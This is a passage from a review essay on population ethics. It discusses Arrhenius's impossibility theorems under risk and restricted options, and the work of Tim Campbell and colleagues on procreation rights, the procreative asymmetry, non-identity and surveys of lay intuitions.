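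Carlson called the model a toy and suggested a more realistic version, in which an excellent life requires a combination of goods such as friendship, knowledge and freedom, none of them superior in itself. This version is more attractive, but at some point improving a drab life must still require a step that isn't small. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas gives much shorter proofs of the theorems and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth. According to Carlson, Thomas had also noticed the role of small steps.

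The gap is harder to defend when we are unsure of the outcomes of our choices. Suppose a policy would reduce one person's risk of losing the higher goods by one in a billion, but take away all the lower goods of everyone else alive. If we go by expected value, Carlson's theory favors the policy. Many people who accept the gap between lives would still say that enough lower goods can make up for a tiny extra risk. Impossibility theorems built on that judgment don't need the assumption that Carlson rejects.

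### Adding risk

The hope that risk makes the paradoxes less serious has some basis. Strictly speaking, the original conditions do not cover gambles, so even a theory that treats all gambles as equally good would not violate them.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025) show in *Population ethics under risk* that state-wise dominance, a standard principle of decision theory, is enough to bring the contradiction back. Under this principle, one option is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one.

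Suppose a coin toss determines the outcomes of three options. If it lands heads, the options lead to A, B and C respectively. If it lands tails, all three lead to the same population, Z. The options differ only if the coin lands heads, so they must be ranked in the same way as A, B and C, and the same paradox arises. The argument doesn't depend on the even odds or on what Z is like. Arrhenius and Stefánsson prove that any set of conditions that is inconsistent when outcomes are certain is also inconsistent when they are uncertain, once we add dominance.

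Some philosophers reject dominance because they think it matters whether people get a fair chance, not only how things turn out. Arrhenius and Stefánsson present a conflict between two conditions that doesn't depend on dominance. Under the first, we may slightly lower the chance of an excellent population if enough mediocre lives are added to the alternative. The second limits how much of that chance we should give up, however many mediocre lives are added. Repeated small reductions eventually exceed this limit, unless they shrink so fast that their total never reaches it.

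Risk also creates new problems for familiar theories. Suppose an average utilitarian can choose A for certain, with everyone at 90, or a gamble with a 99 percent chance of C, with everyone at 2, and a 1 percent chance of a population with everyone at 10,000. The gamble's expected average is about 102, so average utilitarianism favors it, even though it will almost certainly lead to the drab lives the theory was supposed to avoid.

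Total utilitarianism faces a worse version of this problem. Compare A, in which a million people live at 90, with a gamble that has a 99 percent chance of a billion people at −90 and a 1 percent chance of ten trillion people at 1. The gamble has an expected total of 10.9 billion, against 90 million for A, so the theory implies that we should choose an almost certain catastrophe over a million wonderful lives.

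Arrhenius and Stefánsson show that every theory with no upper limit on value has this kind of problem if it maximizes expected value. They acknowledge that this is, in a sense, a general feature of expected utility theory. The average utilitarian can easily reply that nobody's life could be as good as 10,000. If 100 is the limit, the gamble's expected average is below 3. This does not help the total utilitarian, for whom adding people can always make the unlikely outcome better. A cap on the total value of a population would help, but Arrhenius and Stefánsson are skeptical of such caps.

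Dominance under risk can also support total utilitarianism. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) presents a new argument from weak assumptions for a family of theories. According to the simplest of these, we should maximize the expected sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. That theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion, so considering risk may make the conclusion harder to avoid.

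### Limiting the options

In his final report, Arrhenius said it was more promising to consider only feasible options. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears had made two separate arguments of this kind in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (2021).

Their simpler argument is that rival theories may agree about the options we actually have. Suppose both total and average welfare rise steadily as an economy cuts its carbon emissions, up to full decarbonization. Total and average utilitarianism may disagree about how much worse a 90 percent cut would be than a 100 percent cut, but both rank the 100 percent cut first.

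A more realistic example is investment in the education and well-being of young women in developing countries. This improves the women's lives, and some choose to have fewer children. A total utilitarian counts the missing lives as a loss. But if having fewer children slows climate change and so allows more good lives later, both total and average welfare rise, and we can support the policy without knowing which theory is right.

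This agreement depends on the facts they assume. The total utilitarian agrees only if the later gain in lives exceeds the earlier loss. That is in some tension with Budolfson and Spears's own finding that even an impossibly fast demographic change would cut emissions in 2050 by only about 10 percent. Arrhenius and colleagues also recognize that a politician with limited influence may need to know how much worse a 95 percent cut is than a full one, because securing the last 5 percent could mean giving up a health care reform. Agreement about the best option does not establish how much worse the alternatives are.

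Their other argument is that the theorems' conditions apply to populations of any size, but humanity will only ever choose among populations below some enormous limit, such as the number of atoms in the universe. We could therefore restrict the conditions to populations below that limit. Arrhenius and colleagues prove that some theories satisfy restricted versions of the conditions in one of Arrhenius's early theorems and still avoid the original Repugnant Conclusion. One such theory adds up welfare below the limit and lets the value of extra people level off above it.

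They also explain why this may not be enough. Suppose the limit is 10⁵⁸ people, which is Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated human lives the universe's energy could support. Suppose also that an excellent life is at least a hundred times as good as one barely worth living. Then for any population of up to 10⁵⁶ people at some very high level of welfare, the theory still prefers a larger population with lives barely worth living. Parfit introduced the Repugnant Conclusion with ten billion people, which is well within that range, so the theory still implies most of what repelled him.

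In the earlier example, C has only 100 million people, so no plausible limit on population size excludes it. A restriction that avoids the paradox has to exclude something else, such as A, B and C all being available at the same time.

One practical defense of such a restriction is that a theory meant to guide action only has to cover choices we might face. But we make choices one after another, so a government can move from A to B in one decade and from B to C in the next without ever having had all three options at once. Another defense is that our intuitions about huge populations are unreliable. That gives us reason to doubt the conditions when they are applied to huge populations, but not when they are applied to a population of 100 million.

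An appendix in the chapter's page proofs raises a different objection, that it is unnatural for the value of extra people to follow a different pattern beyond the limit. It claims that if value is a smooth function of population size and follows total utilitarianism below the limit, it must do so everywhere, which would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. This does not follow, because a curve can be straight up to a point and then bend so gradually that it is smooth everywhere. Ruling this out requires the stronger assumption that the function is analytic, and it is hard to see a moral reason to accept that.

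### Meeting the conditions to a degree

The climate program explored treating the conditions as ideals that a theory can meet to different degrees, rather than as pass-or-fail tests. Arrhenius reported that this makes the theorems' consequences less severe, because some theories come closer to the ideals than others and should have priority in guiding action.

This seems a sensible way to treat an inconsistent set of attractive principles. We already do it informally when we say that one theory's drawbacks are worse than another's. But it is hard to measure how far a theory falls short. Counting violated conditions is crude, because we can often split one condition into two or combine two into one. We might instead measure the proportion of cases in which a theory goes wrong, but there are infinitely many possible populations, so the proportion depends on how we sample them.

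The severity of the violations seems more relevant, but different violations are hard to compare, and lowering the critical level makes one milder and another worse. With a critical level of 5, it can be better to add someone in misery than people at 3. Lowering the level to 0.1 makes this Sadistic Conclusion much milder. Adding people at 3 is now an improvement, and it takes more than 200 people at 0.05 to be worse than one person at −10. But enough people at 0.2 are now also better than any population of excellent lives, whereas before they had to be above 5.

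To choose the best level, we would have to decide how to weigh repugnance against sadism. People who disagree about which condition to reject will probably disagree about this too. The approach wouldn't give a complete ranking, but it could still rule out theories that do worse than a rival on every condition, which is more than the pass-or-fail method offers.

### Is there a paradox to escape?

Broome said at the 2023 conference that Parfit's continuum argument is invalid for a reason that has nothing to do with incommensurability. If he is right, we don't need Chang's parity to interrupt the series of small losses in quality.

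Broome does not say in the abstract where the argument fails, but an argument of this form can have a gap. Suppose the premise is only that for every population, some larger population at a slightly lower level is better. The levels could then fall from 90 to 85, to 82.5, to 81.25 and so on, halving the remaining distance to 80 each time. Every step satisfies the premise, but the levels stay above 80, so the series never reaches lives barely worth living.

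Arrhenius and Stefánsson close this gap with a stronger premise called Quantity, under which a large enough population at any slightly lower level is at least as good. They also fix a maximum size for a slight difference, so we can take equal steps of that size and reach the bottom in a finite number of steps. Quantity is easier to reject than the weaker premise, but the derivation of the contradiction is valid. The Mere Addition Paradox does not use a long series, so it would still hold even if Broome's objection to Parfit is correct.

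Knutsson (2024) makes a more radical challenge in an essay on the state of the field. He believes that philosophers such as Clark Wolf and Christoph Fehige had published most of the right answers by the 1990s. In his view, there is no positive welfare, only more or less suffering, and the best possible population is empty. The theorems pose no problem for him because he rejects the conditions that generate them, including the claim that making happy people happier can ever compensate for making someone else's suffering worse.

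Arrhenius usually responds to a disputed condition by replacing it with a weaker one. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) does this for the condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. The replacement, Weak Quality Addition, allows us to prefer a vast number of drab lives to a few excellent ones, except when any number of terrible lives can come with the drab ones. Total utilitarians who accept the Repugnant Conclusion therefore still face the theorem, and have to accept this much worse trade as well.

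Knutsson objects to that trade, so this weakening has no force against him. He has to reject the General Non-Extreme Priority condition. Most people would probably accept slightly more suffering for someone in chronic pain if, in return, a billion people went from lives barely worth living to wonderful ones. The condition requires only that some number of beneficiaries be enough, but Knutsson thinks that no number is.

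*Précis Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2017) claims that the theorems are a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal. This is too strong if it means that every such theory has to give up something its supporters believe. Welfare matters a great deal on Knutsson's view, which is consistent and doesn't require him to give up anything he wants to keep. But his view also implies that a world of ten billion wonderful lives and one headache is worse than a world with nobody in it. The theorems are still a problem for anyone who cannot accept that implication.

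## Tim Campbell and colleagues on procreation, non-identity and public opinion

The impossibility theorems compare whole populations, but most people encounter population ethics when deciding whether to have a child. Tim Campbell, one of the Handbook's editors, has written on several moral questions raised by that decision. He defended his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University in October 2015, and his research covers population ethics, personal identity and the value of radically new kinds of experience. With Jeff McMahan, James Goodrich and Ketan Ramakrishnan, he edited two volumes on Derek Parfit's legacy, *Principles and Persons* (2021) and *Ethics and Existence* (2022). His undated staff page, *Tim Campbell*, lists him as a researcher at the institute, but it also lists a 2022 article as forthcoming, so it may not show his current post.

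### How many children can everyone have?

In 1994 a United Nations conference recognized that all couples and individuals have a basic right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have. In *Universal procreation rights and future generations*, Campbell, the demographer Martin Kolk, and Mosquera (2022) argue, partly on demographic grounds, that such a universal right must have a limit.

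Replacement fertility, the number of children per woman at which each generation is the same size as the last, is slightly above two. If women have *F* children on average and nearly all the children survive, each generation is about *F*/2 times as large as the one before. The table starts from eight billion people and assumes 30 years per generation.

| Generations | Years | Population at 3 children per woman | Population at 2.2 children per woman |
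|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 12 billion (1.5 times) | 8.8 billion (1.1 times) |
| 5 | 150 | 61 billion (7.6 times) | 13 billion (1.6 times) |
| 10 | 300 | 461 billion (58 times) | 21 billion (2.6 times) |
| 20 | 600 | 26.6 trillion (3,325 times) | 54 billion (6.7 times) |

Estimates of how many people the earth can support vary enormously, but the differences have little effect on the sustainable average number of children per woman. At three children per woman, the population would pass 50 billion within five generations and 500 billion soon after the tenth. Settling other planets would not raise the sustainable average much either. Even if humanity could keep growing by 0.2 percent a year forever, it would be only about 2.1 children.

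Campbell and colleagues draw two constraints from this. One is that universal rights must be compossible, meaning that everyone can hold them at once. Suppose two people share a cake and each has a right to eat more than half. If one of them does so, her act is permissible because she is exercising her right. But it is also impermissible, because it stops the other from exercising his right and she has a duty not to interfere. No act can be both, so they can't both have the right. A right to three children has the same structure, except that the people whose rights conflict live in different centuries.

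This argument seems to prove too much, since people also compete for jobs and spouses. Campbell and colleagues reply that the right to choose a career or a spouse is only a liberty, which doesn't oblige others not to interfere, and that each generation has new people to marry. If procreation were also only a liberty, a government that stopped people from having children would not necessarily violate their rights, which few defenders of procreative freedom want to say.

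The other constraint is egalitarian. Even if conflicting rights are possible, it seems unfair for early generations to use up an opportunity that later ones will want just as much. Campbell and colleagues treat the opportunity to have children as a finite resource, like timber or coal, and appeal to John Locke's condition that anyone who takes from a common stock must leave enough and as good for others.

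They conclude that any universal right to have children extends no further than the replacement level, or about two per woman. Having a third child is not always wrong, but they consider it a privilege. Unlike Conly's case for limiting family size, their argument doesn't assume that a larger population makes anyone's life worse. People in a crowded future could all be happy and still have fewer choices than their ancestors. The possible remedies they mention are tradable entitlements to have children and a personal carbon budget that covers reproduction as well as travel and consumption.

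The arithmetic is sound, but birth rates have fallen. The European average was 1.55 children per woman in 2018, and at the program's final conference Dean Spears spoke on why demographers expect the world's population to peak soon. If the whole world had 1.55 children per woman, eight billion people would become about 625 million after ten generations. A woman with five children would then not deprive anyone of anything, because the population would never come near its limit.

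The compossibility argument is supposed to hold despite this, because it concerns what would happen if enough people used the right, whether or not they want to. But we accept other rights that could not be honoured if enough people used them. Every bank customer has a right to withdraw her savings, and the bank has a duty to pay her, although it could not pay everyone on the same day. The right is real because most customers leave their money in the bank. A right to three children could work the same way while most people want one or two.

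The egalitarian constraint depends even more on what people actually do, and it offers little guidance when fertility is low. Mosquera (2022), in *Rule-consequentialism, procreative freedom, and future generations*, treats very low fertility as a problem in its own right, since it could eventually lead to extinction. Extinction would end all opportunities to have children, but it is hard to call that an unequal distribution, because no one would remain to have less than a fair share.

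Karim Jebari and Kolk argue that if parents used sex selection to have more daughters, the population would be likely to grow faster (in Campbell and Torpman (2023), *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 5*). If 60 percent of children were girls, for example, a woman with two children would have 1.2 daughters on average, and the population would grow by a fifth each generation. The replacement level would fall to about 1.7 children per woman, and by Campbell and colleagues' argument, the two-child limit on the right to have children would fall with it.

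Kolk and Emma Engström also presented work at the 2023 conference on how much population matters for the environment, using a standard formula that multiplies population, income per person and the impact of each unit of income. Many forecasts assume such large technological improvements that population and income become fairly unimportant for climate change. If technology cuts emissions per unit of income by 95 percent, a population that is 10 percent larger raises total emissions from 5 to 5.5 percent of what they would otherwise have been. Kolk and Engström expect both factors to matter more for land use, where they do not foresee technology making population irrelevant.

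### Reasons to create people

A limit on the right to have children doesn't settle whether there is any moral reason to have them. According to the procreative asymmetry, the misery a child would suffer is a strong reason not to create the child, but the happiness a child would enjoy is no reason to create it. Many people find both claims obvious, but it is hard to explain why misery and happiness should differ in this way without assuming the asymmetry.

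The philosopher Johann Frick tried to do so in 2020 by comparing children to promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that the world will contain more kept ones. Frick thinks welfare works similarly. We have reason to make people happy for their own sake, so the reason depends on there being someone to make happy, and nobody misses out if we never create the child.

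Krister Bykvist and Campbell call this the most comprehensive account of the asymmetry so far, but they reject it in a paper in Arrhenius, Campbell and colleagues (2021), *Studies on climate ethics and future generations vol. 4*. Their main objection concerns a couple who decide against having a child who would suffer terribly. Frick agrees that the couple acted on a good reason, even though the child never existed. But then some reasons that concern a particular person do not depend on that person's existence, and he has to explain why reasons to create happy people are different. Bykvist and Campbell think that he only restates the asymmetry here.

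Frick also gives a more formal version. He starts with a single requirement, that we have a reason to ensure that *if* we create a person, that person's life is worth living. If a child's life would unavoidably be miserable, we can meet the requirement only by not creating the child, which gives us the first half of the asymmetry.

The second half is harder to derive. The requirement does not imply that there is a reason to create a happy child, but such a reason could still come from another source. Bykvist and Campbell add that parents who create a happy child meet the requirement, as do childless couples, so both have done something they had a strong moral reason to do. But the asymmetry is supposed to mean that there is no moral reason to create the child for its own sake.

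Frick needs a further principle for the non-identity problem, because parents who can create either a moderately happy child or a different, very happy one seem to have a reason to choose the second. He proposes that anyone who creates a person has reason to want that person's life to go as well as it possibly could. Suppose the best possible life is at 100, and the parents can have a child at 60, a different child at 90 or no child. Bykvist and Campbell consider two ways to turn Frick's proposal into a reason for action:

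- If the parents should regret any shortfall from the best possible life, the child at 60 gives them 40 points to regret and the child at 90 gives them 10. But having no child leaves nothing to regret, so they have a reason not to create a child with a wonderful life.
- If they should instead be glad about how well the child's life goes, the child at 90 comes out ahead of the child at 60. But having either child now looks better than having none, and the asymmetry is gone.

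A defender of Frick can answer the main objection by arguing that if we create a miserable child, she can complain that we have failed her, whereas if we don't create a happy child, there is nobody we have failed. On this view, the reasons against an outcome come from the people who would exist in it, so the complaint a person would have had can explain why we were right not to create her, even though she never exists. Frick says something close to this in an endnote.

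Bykvist and Campbell can fairly ask why complaints about an outcome should count while gratitude for it does not. That is another asymmetry, though perhaps a less mysterious one, since we accept something similar for promises, and every explanation leaves something unexplained. Their criticism considerably weakens Frick's claim that he can derive both halves of the procreation asymmetry from a common source, but it does not show that the asymmetry is false.

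### Harm without making anyone worse off

Even if the government in the fuel example has not made future people worse off, it may still have harmed or benefited them in some other sense. Bykvist and Campbell defend this possibility in "Persson's Merely Possible Persons", which the Institute for Futures Studies counted among the climate program's important results.

Bykvist and Campbell argue that creating someone can benefit or harm that person without making the person better or worse off. Benefits are usually comparative. A medicine benefits you if you are better off with it than you would have been without it. Existence does not seem to fit this pattern. If existing were better for you than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for you, but there would have been no "you" for it to be worse for. They avoid the comparison by saying that a life full of good things is good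 for the person who lives it, and a life of agony is bad for that person, whatever we say about non-existence.

This answers one of the questions in *Valuing Future Lives*. The 99 million extra people in population B gain something by existing, even if they are no better off than if they had never existed. It also gives a simple explanation of why creating a miserable child wrongs that child. It explains less about the fuel example, where future people have lives worth living and so benefit from the policy in this sense. To explain what is wrong with the policy, we would have to say that giving some people a smaller benefit can be worse than giving a larger benefit to others who would have existed instead.

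Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert argue in Roussos and Bowman (2021), *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 3*, that we can coherently say that existing is better or worse for a person than not existing. One way to allow this is to say that the comparison is true only if the person exists. You can then be glad that your life is better for you than not existing, without implying that non-existence would have been bad for someone who never existed. If this works, the non-comparative notion is unnecessary here.

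The non-comparative notion of benefit also has to be supplemented with the ordinary, comparative one. Suppose a doctor raises a patient's welfare from −10 to −5. The patient's life is still bad, but the doctor has benefited the patient, and only a comparison can explain why. Those who want to keep the procreative asymmetry have a different worry. If creating happy people benefits them, and we have reason to benefit people, we seem to have reason to create happy people.

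Parfit preferred an impersonal solution to the non-identity problem, on which one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for nobody. Campbell's chapter "Personal Identity and Impersonal Ethics", in *Principles and Persons*, examines how this view relates to Parfit's theory of what persons are. Parfit held that a person's survival consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as the one between an experience and a later memory of it. If so, the boundaries between lives are less deep than most people assume, and it may matter less who has a good life than how much good there is. On that view, the fuel policy is easy to criticize. But if only the amount of good matters, the Repugnant Conclusion follows.

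Contractualism is a less impersonal alternative. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. The non-identity problem is a difficulty for this view, because it is hard to see why people would reject a principle to which they owe their existence. Rahul Kumar suggested that the objection can come from a standpoint that different possible people might occupy, such as "the child of these parents". Emil Andersson, Arrhenius and Campbell replied in a 2023 working paper that this leaves us with no good way to tell one standpoint from another. If "the child these parents conceive in June" counts as a separate standpoint, for instance, the non-identity problem returns.

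Campbell has also applied the idea of harm to individual emissions. Broome holds that each person's emissions cause serious harm, and he had argued earlier that people can meet their duty not to cause harm by paying for offsets. According to Roussos and Bowman, Campbell finds these views in tension and resolves the tension by treating the duty as a duty to limit risk rather than to avoid harm. Planting trees cannot undo an injury a flight has already caused, but it may leave everyone facing about the same risk as before. Orri Stefánsson rejects offsetting altogether. He thinks we owe it to particular people not to harm them, so we cannot make up for harming one person by protecting another.

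### What laypeople think

Arguments in population ethics often begin with judgments that "most people" supposedly share. Malcolm Fairbrother, Campbell, Bykvist and Arrhenius tested some of these judgments by asking laypeople to choose between imaginary futures that formed a version of the Mere Addition Paradox. The table uses the letters from the earlier example, though in the experiment the original people gained nothing in B.

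| Choice | Most preferred | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A few excellent lives (A), or the same lives plus many barely worth living (B) | A | Adding lives worth living can make things worse |
| The unequal population (B), or an equal one with more total welfare (C) | C | Equality and higher total welfare are an improvement |
| A few excellent lives (A), or the large, equal population (C) | A | Quality matters more than quantity |

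These preferences form a consistent ranking, with A first, C second and B last. Most participants therefore avoided the paradox at its first step, which many philosophers have considered the hardest to reject. The researchers suggest that laypeople may dislike inequality and that they clearly value quality of life over the number of people. Whether the futures would contain the same people made no difference.

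The abstract gives no percentages, so the results don't show that most individuals held all three views. If 60 percent of participants made each choice, it's possible that no one made all three. If 80 percent made each choice, at least 40 percent must have made all three. It would also be useful to know whether participants still prefer A when the original people gain from the change, as they do in the version with Dominance Addition.

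Other studies have found a preference for quality. In the climate program's first survey, covering Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China, a clear majority put quality of life ahead of population size, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' 2019 self-evaluation. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a survey of 198 people in Britain, 69 percent of whom preferred a population of 2 million living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75 years. The larger population would have had 24 times as many years of life in total. But the preference for longer lives began to reverse at around 150 years, so respondents didn't always prefer quality to quantity.

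Such answers are easy to misread, because people who choose A may be imagining which world they would like to be born into rather than judging which is better. *The psychology of population ethics* acknowledges that participants can misinterpret abstract dilemmas. It also suggests that when intuitions conflict, we can try to find out which ones come from unreliable ways of thinking, or accept that we are uncertain which theory is right.

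A poll can test a philosopher's claim that a premise is obvious to everyone. If most people reject mere addition when they first see it, its defenders need an argument for it. But even a perfectly conducted poll cannot establish whether A is better than B, because most people could be wrong and few participants will have considered what their answers imply. Someone who says that adding lives barely worth living makes the world worse may be dismayed to learn that, on critical-level views, it can then be better to add a person in misery than to add enough of those lives.

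In her abstract for the 2023 conference, Melinda Roberts distinguishes common-sense morality, which she thinks we can probably ignore, from the deeply held and widely shared convictions that seem to support morality itself. She allows that polls may be different from common sense. A quick choice between two futures is weak evidence of a deep conviction, but the evidence would be stronger if people agreed across countries and after discussion.

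In a second study in the same four countries, Fairbrother, Arrhenius, Bykvist and Campbell examined support for policies to reduce either global warming or public debt, both of which involve giving something up now for the sake of people who come later. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' 2021 summary, people who trusted their political system were more confident that the policies would work and more willing to make sacrifices for others. Trust mattered more than concern about the problem. The first survey had found that prompting people to think about future generations did not make them more willing to sacrifice for the environment.

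Respondents who expected future generations to be richer were more willing to sacrifice. This conflicts with a common argument in economics that if our descendants will be richer than we are, we should sacrifice less for them, because an extra krona will be worth less to them than to us. The result suggests that few people reason this way when they decide whether to support a climate policy, but it doesn't refute the economists' claim about what we should do.

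The institute concluded that governments should promote political trust to motivate people to make sacrifices for the future. This would work only if trust causes people to be more willing to make sacrifices, rather than merely accompanying that willingness. General optimism could explain much of the link between the two, since a person who thinks society is doing well may trust politicians, expect her grandchildren to be rich and believe that a carbon tax will work.
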